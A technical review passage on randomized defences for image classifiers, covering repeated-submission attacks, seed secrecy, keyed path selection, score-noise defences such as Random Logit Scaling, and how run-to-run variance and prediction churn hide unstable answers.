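Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, ran a similar test on 256 pictures. They had found errors in the way earlier attacks computed gradients through the purifier, and corrected them. They also measured a majority vote over the ten draws. The table gives accuracy under attack for two purifiers, DiffPure and GDMP:

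| Purifier and test | Average draw | Right on all ten draws | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, *DiffHammer* | 42.54% | 22.66% | – |
| GDMP, *DiffHammer* | 41.64% | 27.54% | – |
| DiffPure, *DiffBreak* | – | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| GDMP, *DiffBreak* | – | 7.03% | 16.80% |

These results also show that using the average survival rate in the formula gives a poor estimate. If every picture had a 42.54% chance of surviving each draw, only 0.02% would survive all ten, but 22.66% did, because some pictures survive nearly every draw and others almost none. In between, 46.3% of the pictures attacked on DiffPure failed on some of the ten draws but not all.

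Part of the drop would occur without an attack. DiffPure classified unaltered pictures correctly on 90.98% of draws, but it classified only 76.56% of the pictures correctly on all ten draws. An attacker could therefore get almost a quarter of them misclassified at least once in ten tries by submitting them unaltered.

The figures for all ten draws in *DiffBreak* probably understate robustness to ten real submissions. The attack runs for up to 100 steps, checks ten draws after each, and stops at the first success, so it can get up to 1,000 chances to find a draw on which the defence fails. The final picture would still have to succeed again on the service's own draws. In slides on *DiffBreak*, Kassis also warns that worst-case tests over several draws understate robustness.

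Another test in *DiffBreak* is closer to real resubmission. The attack ran for 20 steps, and the finished picture then went through 20 draws. With a smaller classifier, 30.86% of pictures survived all 20 with DiffPure and 10.55% with GDMP. The vote in the table looks much better than a single draw that the attacker can repeat, but an attack that makes smooth changes across the whole picture, without keeping to the per-pixel limit, cut the vote's accuracy to at most 3.13%.

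Random purification can weaken a classifier that was already robust. Wang, Fu and colleagues put DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained classifier with a robust accuracy of 60.0%. Under their attack, the combination was right on 53.65% of draws, and only 35.55% of pictures were classified correctly on all ten draws. Without DiffPure, the classifier would have kept its 60.0% accuracy however often the attacker resubmitted the same pictures.

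The published results for HRS, RNA and CTRW do not include a test of this kind. RNA's paths share nearly all their weights, so they probably fail on the same pictures more often than two draws of a purifier do. If so, RNA would lose less to repeated attempts but also gain less from the random draw, because the draw only protects against pictures that fool the network on some draws and not others, and a persistent attacker eventually gets those pictures through.

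### Where the attacker can try again

Repeated attempts are realistic when they take little effort, carry little risk and need to succeed only once. Someone trying to get a banned picture past an open web service's filter can keep uploading it until it gets through. Kassis and colleagues give spam and phishing filters as examples, since these often keep no record of earlier attempts. A login system, by contrast, can block an account after about ten failures.

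Even with a limit of ten attempts, each attempt must succeed less than about 0.5% of the time to keep the attacker's overall chance of success below 5%. The limit also has to apply to the person, not just the account, or the attacker will open more accounts.

The single-draw figure applies when a failed attempt ends the attack, as at a gate where a guard stops anyone the system rejects. But a camera that classifies every frame separately may give the attacker dozens of draws in one pass, so the system would have to keep one draw for the whole visit. Randomness may also help if the attacker has to prepare the picture on the spot. In one comparison from *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, an attack needed fewer than 20 steps to reach 80% confidence in the wrong class without randomness, and about 140 steps to reach 60% against the strongest random version.

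Retrying the same picture matters less to an attacker who doesn't care which picture is misclassified. With ten different pictures, such an attacker would almost certainly also fool a fixed network with 60% robust accuracy at least once.

### Keeping the draw secret

Software usually calculates its random numbers from a starting number called a seed. Anyone who knows the seed and the method can calculate the same numbers and predict the path. If a server uses its start time in seconds as the seed, an attacker who knows the day has only 86,400 seeds to try, and can use the service's answers to rule out the wrong ones, as with a fixed path. A generator designed for simulations may be unsafe even if its seed is hard to guess, because its past outputs can reveal its future ones. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* therefore calls for a cryptographic generator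 with an unpredictable key, and its own defence picks a new key for every query.

An attacker who can predict the draw faces an ordinary network, which is what a fixed-randomness test measures. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* reports that DiffPure's accuracy under PGD was 88% with fresh noise, 83% when it alternated between two seeds, and 67% when it reused one seed. DiffPure is an exception to the paper's general finding that random defences lose nothing when made deterministic. The two-seed figure may be too high, since an attacker who knows both seeds could design a change that fools both draws.

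A predictable seed also invalidates the guarantee of randomized smoothing, because the attacker can look for a change that fools the model on those particular noisy copies of the input. But in the paper's tests, knowing the noise hardly improved PGD attacks once the vote used five or more copies.

### Tying the path to the picture

A designer can make the network calculate its path from the picture and a secret key, so that an attacker who resubmits the same picture doesn't get a new draw. A keyed hash function would turn the picture and the key into a number that looks random to anyone without the key. In the network with eight paths, the network would use three binary digits of that number to choose between A1 and A2, B1 and B2, and C1 and C2.

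The same picture then always takes the same path and gets the same answer, so honest users don't see answers change. An attacker gains nothing by resubmitting a picture that failed, or by sending the same picture a hundred times and averaging the scores. The service doesn't need to remember earlier submissions for this to work.

But if the attacker changes one pixel by one level, the hash gives an unrelated number and the network effectively makes a new draw. So small a change hardly affects whether the picture fools any given path. If the original would fool 10% of paths, at least one of ten near-copies will succeed about 65% of the time, the same as for ten submissions to an ordinary random-path network.

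A standard test might miss this weakness. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* defines a security game in which the attacker may submit only one altered version of each original. This rule prevents double counting, since a near-copy of a successful picture will probably succeed too. With keyed paths, however, a near-copy of an unsuccessful picture is a new attempt, so a tester should allow many near-copies.

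The designer could compute the hash from a coarse version of the picture, so that most tiny changes leave the path unchanged. That would make new draws harder to get, but it would also keep the path fixed while the attacker tests small changes, which makes an ordinary black-box attack easier. The key also has to stay secret for as long as it is in use. If it leaks, an attacker with the weights can test near-copies of a picture in private until one fools the path it selects, and then submit only that one.

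### Attackers who see only the scores

Randomness causes more trouble for black-box attackers, who have to estimate the gradient from differences in the scores. They can raise and lower one pixel value by a tiny amount *h*, then divide the difference between the resulting losses by 2*h*. In *Output Randomization*, Park, Khan and colleagues (2021) used *h* = 0.0001 and added noise to the scores. If the loss is simply one score and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, the gradient estimate has an error of about 70. Attackers would have to average about 5,000 repetitions for every pixel value to reduce that error to 1.

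On ImageNet, this amount of noise reduced the success rate of one query attack from 100% to 73% and of another from 92% to 58%. Ten times as much noise reduced the rates to 2% and 7%. A third attack still failed on smaller images when it averaged several queries, but succeeded when it chose its steps differently. The noise did little to stop a white-box attacker, who overcame it by averaging a few samples.

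A random-path network should have a similar effect, because two nearly identical pictures may get different scores only because they took different paths. Attackers can detect this by sending the same input several times. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) describes an attacker who does this and discards every input that gets inconsistent answers. In its simulation, this raised the rate of effective attacks by 16.7%.

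### Random Logit Scaling

*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, July 2026) describes a defence that multiplies the network's raw class scores, called logits, by a random positive number *m* at each query. If the network gives "cat" 60% and "dog" 40%, an *m* of 0.5 changes this to about 55% and 45%, and an *m* of 10 to about 98% and 2%. The predicted class never changes, so clean accuracy is unaffected. But an attacker who sees the score for "cat" fall cannot tell whether the last change to the picture caused it or *m* was smaller.

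They tested it with the Square attack, which changes square patches of the picture and keeps the changes that seem to help. The limit was 0.05, or nearly 13 levels, on 2,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. To account for the randomness, the attacker used EOT on the outputs, averaging up to ten queries per step over 1,000 steps. The table gives the attack's success rate against this defence and three older ones:

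| What the defence randomises | 1 query per step | 5 queries | 10 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input, less noise | 56.76% | 77.36% | 82.70% |
| Input, more noise | 57.01% | 67.19% | 74.17% |
| Output scores, by adding noise | 56.51% | 66.41% | 69.91% |
| Values inside the network | 58.90% | 66.81% | 71.59% |
| Logits, *m* from 0.5 to 10 | 40.48% | 50.50% | 55.48% |
| Logits, *m* from 0.5 to 1,000 | 36.34% | 41.22% | 42.53% |

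Random Logit Scaling did best, but averaging is probably not the best attack on it. The defence multiplies every logit by the same *m*, so an attacker who receives the scaled logits can cancel *m* by dividing one difference between logits by another. Logits of 4, 3 and 1 become 40, 30 and 10 when *m* is 10, but the gap between the first two is still a third of the gap between the first and the last. The attacker can therefore use a single query to tell how close the runner-up is.

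The defence also does not remove any adversarial examples. A white-box attacker can ignore the scaling. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge that the defence does not stop attackers who use only the predicted class, and that enough repeated queries can cancel the randomness.

Random Logit Scaling randomises outputs, not paths, so its results do not carry over to random-path networks. Defences that add noise to the input or inside the network are a closer comparison because, like random paths, they can change the predicted class. Averaging ten queries per step raised the attack's success against these defences from below 60% to between 72% and 83%, but took many more queries. Against the weaker input noise, successful attacks used a mean of 48 queries without averaging and about 1,830 with it, so a service that limits queries could still benefit from the randomness.

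## How much accuracy fluctuates, and what the average hides

A random-path network can give different answers about the same unaltered picture even when nobody is attacking it. Designers often call this instability, but the word covers four different problems:

- The network's average accuracy over its draws may be lower than an ordinary network's.
- Its measured accuracy may change when somebody repeats the test.
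- It may answer differently when it gets the same picture again.
- Its paths may differ in accuracy, which matters to an owner who fixes one of them.

A network's measured accuracy can stay almost the same from run to run even when hundreds of its answers change.

### Lower average accuracy

HRS, which picks one version of each block at random, loses little accuracy when its blocks get more versions, but much more when it gets a third switching block. Wang and colleagues measured clean accuracy on CIFAR-10:

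| Switching blocks | Versions per block | Paths | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 | 79.17% |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 78.78% |
| 2 | 5 | 25 | 78.74% |
| 3 | 5 | 125 | 74.92% |
| 2 | 10 | 100 | 78.93% |
| 2 | 20 | 400 | 78.76% |
| 2 | 30 | 900 | 78.69% |

The number of paths doesn't reliably predict the accuracy loss, since accuracy fell by over four points with 125 paths and by half a point with 900. One likely reason is that each new block has to work with every version of the blocks below it, and a third block adds more variation. Wang and colleagues treat the number of blocks as a way to trade accuracy for protection, because the third block also made attacks less successful at most of the limits tested.

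In RNA, which picks a type of normalisation at random in each layer, more choice lowered both clean and robust accuracy. Dong and colleagues varied the group size, which is the number of feature maps that share one average. Each layer could choose any size in the range, with either stored averages or averages from the picture itself:

| Group sizes allowed | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 |
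|---|---|---|
| 1 to 64 | 61.72% | 46.42% |
| 1 to 16 | 70.99% | 49.74% |
| 1 to 4 | 78.26% | 56.29% |
| 1 only | 84.29% | 60.69% |

The network with the widest choice kept 75% of its clean accuracy under attack, compared with 72% for the one with the narrowest. The extra paths may therefore have given slightly more protection, but they lowered accuracy by far more than that protection restored. When all layers had to use the same type, the widest range reached 73.81% clean accuracy, which means that much of the loss came from letting every layer choose separately. A mixture of batch, instance, group and layer normalisation failed to train, with an accuracy of 10.45%, about what guessing gives with ten classes.

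Random draws do not always lower average accuracy. The final version of RNA, which uses only group size 1, was 2.45 points more accurate on clean pictures than the ordinary adversarially trained network. CTRW, which multiplies the values entering one layer by random weights, was 1.85 points more accurate. But when Ma and colleagues also randomised the values leaving that layer, clean accuracy fell from 83.69% to 72.69%, and accuracy under PGD-20 fell by about 20 points.

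### Variation between test runs

Wang and colleagues report standard deviations in accuracy of 0.27, 0.20 and 0.23 points for HRS with 10, 20 and 30 versions in each of two blocks. The figure was 0.03 points for activation pruning, 0.07 for random noise and 0.25 for the strongest dropout. They do not explain what they repeated, but it was probably the test and not the training. Repeated training would also have changed the ordinary network's accuracy, and they give no deviation for that network.

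For CTRW, Ma and colleagues repeated the evaluation and give a mean and standard deviation for two networks:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.69% ± 0.20 | 69.27% ± 0.28 |
| WideResNet-34 | 85.87% ± 0.18 | 70.87% ± 0.31 |

The PGD-20 figures in their main results, 69.48% and 71.34%, are slightly higher than these means. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion about the defence, but a mean over several runs is better to report than the result of a single run. Dong and colleagues give no deviation for repeated tests of RNA.

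A low deviation between runs does not mean that individual pictures get stable answers.

### How single pictures add up to a test result

Let pᵢ be the probability that the network classifies picture *i* correctly on a new draw. The result for that picture is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and it has a variance of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). This is zero for a picture that is always right or always wrong, and highest, at 0.25, for one that is right half the time. The measured accuracy *A* is the average of *N* such results. If every picture gets its own draw, the results are independent and their variances add up:

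Var(A) = (1/N²) · Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The standard deviation is the square root of this variance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses the same formula for language models, which can also answer the same question differently each time.

Suppose a test has 10,000 pictures. The network gets each of 1,000 pictures right half the time and the other 9,000 right every time, so its average accuracy is 95%. The variance of its accuracy between runs is 1,000 × 0.25 / 10,000², or 0.0000025, and the standard deviation is 0.16 percentage points. About two runs in three would give an accuracy between 94.84% and 95.16%.

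For any two of these runs, the probability that one is right and the other wrong on picture *i* is 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is one half for each of the 1,000 uncertain pictures. About 500 pictures, or 5% of the test, are therefore right in one run and wrong in the other. Accuracy barely changes because about 250 pictures go from right to wrong and about 250 go the other way.

A larger test set makes the average look even steadier. With 100,000 pictures in the same proportions, the standard deviation falls to 0.05 points, but two runs still disagree on 5% of the pictures.

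The two formulas can be combined to estimate the number of disagreements from the standard deviation:

expected disagreements = 2 · N² · Var(A)

For HRS, a deviation of 0.20 to 0.27 points on 10,000 pictures would mean that two runs disagree on roughly 800 to 1,400 of them. This estimate holds only if Wang and colleagues drew a separate path for each picture.

### One draw for a whole run

Test programs usually process pictures in batches, and it is simpler to draw one path for a batch than one for each picture. Results within the batch are then no longer independent. If a whole run shares one draw, the variance has a second part:

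Var(A) = (1/N²) · [ Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + 2 · Σ Cov(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) ]

Xᵢ is the result for picture *i*, and the second sum covers every pair of pictures. The covariance of a pair is positive if the same paths tend to fail on both pictures, and negative if the paths that fail on one tend to succeed on the other. A run that uses one path for every picture measures that path's accuracy, so the standard deviation across such runs is the standard deviation between fixed paths.

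The same 1,000 uncertain pictures can then give very different results:

| How the network draws paths | Standard deviation | Average number of disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| A new path for each picture | 0.16 points | 500 |
| One path per run; half the paths get all 1,000 right, the rest get none | 5 points | 500 |
| One path per run; half the paths get the first 500 right, the rest get the other 500 | 0 | 500 |

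In the last case, every path is exactly 95% accurate, so repeated tests would always give the same number of correct answers. Two runs on different kinds of path would still give different answers for all 1,000 uncertain pictures.

When attacking CTRW, Ma and colleagues draw one set of random weights per batch, so a run over 10,000 pictures in batches of 128 uses 79 draws. A tester therefore cannot convert their deviations into a number of disagreements, and would need to know how each group draws its paths before comparing the deviations of HRS and CTRW.

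Testers can avoid the problem, and estimate the deviation much better, by giving each picture its own draw and recording every result. In a simulation by Wang (2025), a program answered 100 questions five times. An estimate of the variance based on the five total scores had about 500 times the variance of an estimate based on the individual answers.

### Disagreement on the same picture

Researchers who study updates to deployed models call this kind of disagreement churn. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) defines it as the share of examples on which two models give different predictions:

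C = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1{h_A(xᵢ) ≠ h_B(xᵢ)}

Here h_A and h_B are the two models, and 1{…} is 1 when their predictions differ and 0 otherwise. A model with 90% accuracy and one with 91% can disagree on as few as 1% of examples if the second corrects some of the first's errors and makes no new ones. They can disagree on as many as 19% if they are never wrong on the same example.

*On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves that churn is at most the sum of the two models' error rates. It also notes that churn can be zero however inaccurate the models are, so accuracy alone does not determine it. Two runs of RNA, each with 84.29% clean accuracy, could therefore disagree on between 0% and 31% of the images.

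The published results for HRS, RNA and CTRW give only aggregate figures, so their churn is unknown. The closest measurements come from defences that randomise the input. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* tested randomized smoothing by classifying 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 picture. It then shuffled the answers and grouped them into votes of different sizes to get each picture's error probability at each size. The same method would work for random paths, and a few hundred draws per picture would be enough to find most of the uncertain pictures.

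In the *DiffHammer* tests, DiffPure's answers to unaltered pictures were also unstable, and an ordinary user who submits similar photographs every day would notice the errors. If the network gets a picture right 95% of the time, it has a 64% chance of getting it wrong at least once in 20 queries.

Overall accuracy can also hide an unstable group of pictures. According to *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026), medical statisticians distinguish four levels of stability in models that predict patients' risks: the average, the distribution of predictions, subgroups and individuals. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test pictures in each class. If all 1,000 uncertain pictures in the earlier example were trucks, the network would be right about trucks only half the time, but its overall accuracy would still be a steady 95%.

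### Differences between fixed paths

An owner who fixes one path gets the same answer every time but may have picked a weak path. Cai and colleagues tested this by extracting eight random paths from one trained Ensemble-in-One network. Under transferred attacks at a limit of 0.031, the standard deviation of robust accuracy across the paths was 0.46 points for ResNet-20 and 0.24 points for VGG-16, another standard image classifier.

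Cai and colleagues test on 1,000 pictures by default, so 0.46 points is between four and five pictures. Chance could easily produce such a difference. Suppose all the paths are equally robust in the long run, but any two disagree on 4% of pictures. Their measured accuracies would then have a standard deviation of about 0.45 points. The test is therefore no evidence that some paths are better than others, though it could have missed a small number of weak ones. If 5% of the paths were much weaker, eight random picks would miss all of them about two thirds of the time.

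Networks with similar clean accuracy can differ widely in robustness. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks to recognise handwritten digits, changing only the random seed. The networks' accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. Le and Cao then used a program to try to prove, for each of 100 pictures, that no change within a small limit would alter a network's answer. The proof succeeded for 54.3% of the pictures on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points between networks.

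That result probably exaggerates the risk for paths in one network. The ten networks shared no weights, and Le and Cao stopped training each one when it reached 99.4% accuracy, which kept the accuracies close together. They also found the largest deviation at a limit where robustness was falling steeply, from an average of 81.6% at a slightly smaller limit to 22.3% at a slightly larger one, so small differences between networks had large effects. But the experiment shows that an owner should test the robustness of the particular path they plan to use.

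Testing many paths and keeping the best is also risky, because that path may have scored well on the test pictures only by chance. Le and Cao split their 100 pictures into two halves and compared each network's results on both. For digits, the correlation between the halves was at least 0.966, so networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. For pictures of frost on Mars, it was as low as 0.311. An owner who picks the best path should therefore confirm its robustness on new pictures.

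### Comparing two defences

If two random networks each have a standard deviation of 0.2 points between runs, the difference between their measured accuracies has a standard deviation of 0.28 points. Random path selection alone could then explain a gap of up to about half a point. HRS with 10 versions per block and HRS with 30 differ by 0.24 points in clean accuracy, which is too small to mean much if each figure comes from one run.

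The fluctuation affects the defence efficiency score even more. If the accuracy loss for HRS came from a single run, a deviation of up to 0.23 points either way could change the earlier score of 72 to anywhere from 54 to 109.

Testers can reduce this noise by running each picture several times and averaging the results. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) shows that, for language models, averaging *K* answers to question *i* cuts the variance caused by random answers from σᵢ² to σᵢ²/*K*. Uncertainty about the choice of questions remains, because a different set might have been easier or harder.

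In the example with 10,000 pictures, a single run estimates the accuracy on all pictures of this kind with a standard error of 0.22 points. Averaging ten runs lowers the error to 0.16, but more runs cannot lower it below 0.15. The deviations that Ma and colleagues report measure only the variation between repeated runs on the same pictures. For an accuracy of 83.69% on 10,000 pictures, the full standard error of one run is about 0.37 points, nearly twice the 0.20 they report, if the network draws a separate path for each picture.

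Wang (2025) recommends comparing two models on the same questions and analysing the difference on each. If both models tend to get the same questions wrong, much of the uncertainty from the choice of questions cancels out. For random-path networks, a tester could average each network's results on each picture over ten draws, subtract one network's average from the other's, and calculate the standard error from those differences.

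None of this accounts for variation between training runs, which may be larger. Designers would have to train the whole network several times to measure that variation. Repeated runs also cannot correct for a weak attack.

### Reproducing an error

Suppose a user reports that the network called a cat a dog. If it makes this mistake on 5% of draws, an engineer would need to resubmit the picture 59 times for a 95% chance of seeing the mistake again. Repairs are also hard to verify, because the unrepaired network has a 36% chance of answering correctly 20 times in a row.

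The network's owner can solve this by recording which path produced each answer. Three bits are enough for a network with eight paths, and 20 for RNA. CTRW draws continuous random numbers, so its owner would have to record those numbers or the state of the random number generator. The owner would have to keep any of these records as secret as a seed.

Repeatable answers also allow testers to search for adversarial examples by brute force. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* describes a test that picks between one and six directions in which a picture can change and tries a grid of combinations. The tester then runs PGD in the same directions and checks whether it missed any adversarial examples that the grid found. The paper applies this test to k-Winners-Take-All, a deterministic defence that keeps only the largest activations in each layer. Of the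 pictures for which any method could fool the network, the grid search succeeded on 95% and PGD with one starting point succeeded on 63%. On an undefended network, PGD succeeded on 92%. The gap on the defended network suggests that the defence was masking its gradients.

When a new path is drawn at random for each point on the grid, a wrong answer might come from the change to the picture or from an unlucky path. The paper therefore advises designers of random defences to test a deterministic version as well.

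### Decisions that affect people

Changing answers matter more when somebody acts on them. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that when two models' predictions differ, it is unclear which action to take, and that changes in a model's predictions can disrupt other software built around them. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) argues that a classifier used for critical decisions should always give the same input the same label. It describes how to make a random defence deterministic by fixing the randomness in advance, and trains classifiers with the same fixed randomness they will use later.

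*Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) objects to random classifiers as unfair because they may treat the same person differently each time. It also warns that one earlier method of removing the randomness always gave the same person the same prediction, but typically gave similar people very different ones. A network that chooses its path from a keyed hash of the picture would have a similar problem with nearly identical photographs.

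An auditor can measure how arbitrary a single decision is. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) does this with a measure called self-consistency, based on how often models trained on different samples of the data agree about the same person. For a random-path network, the auditor could submit the same case *B* times. If B₀ runs give one answer and B₁ give the other, the share of pairs of runs that agree is:

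1 − 2 · B₀ · B₁ / (B · (B − 1))

If 19 of 20 runs give the same answer, 90% of pairs of runs agree, compared with 47% if the runs split ten to ten between two answers. The auditor can measure this agreement without knowing the correct answer, which is useful when that answer is disputed or won't be clear until later.

Fixing a path makes the answers to repeated queries consistent, but the choice of path is still somewhat arbitrary. In the example with 1,000 uncertain pictures, a typical fixed path would get about 500 wrong every time. Somebody affected by one of those errors would get the same answer by asking again, even though another path might have been right. An auditor should therefore run the case on several paths, even if the owner uses only one.

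### The costs side by side

The table compares four ways to use the small network from earlier, which has two versions of each of three layers and therefore eight paths. The disagreement row gives the chance that exactly one of two queries is answered correctly for a picture that five of the eight paths classify correctly.

| | New draw per query | Fixed path | Vote over three new paths | Vote over all eight |
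|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers in memory | 6 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Layer computations per answer | 3 | 3 | up to 9 | 14 |
| Disagreement between two queries | 47% | 0% | 41% | 0% |
| Clean accuracy | average of all paths | that of the chosen path | usually higher than the average | usually higher than the average |
| Needed to reproduce an answer | picture and path | picture | picture and three paths | picture |

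Voting over a few random paths helps little when the paths are almost evenly split on a picture, even though it takes up to three times the computation. It works much better when most paths agree. If a picture is classified correctly on 95% of independent draws, a vote over three draws lowers the chance of at least one error in 20 queries from 64% to about 14%. If it is classified correctly on exactly half the draws and the wrong draws all give the same class, adding draws doesn't help. The two runs in the earlier example would still disagree on about 500 pictures even if each answer were a vote over 51 draws.

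A vote over every path always gives the same answer for a given picture, but RNA has too many paths for that. Its owner could instead draw 11 paths once and have them vote on every picture. The answers would then be repeatable, at up to 11 times the computation of a single path. But a white-box attacker who learned which paths were drawn could attack the group as one ordinary deterministic network.
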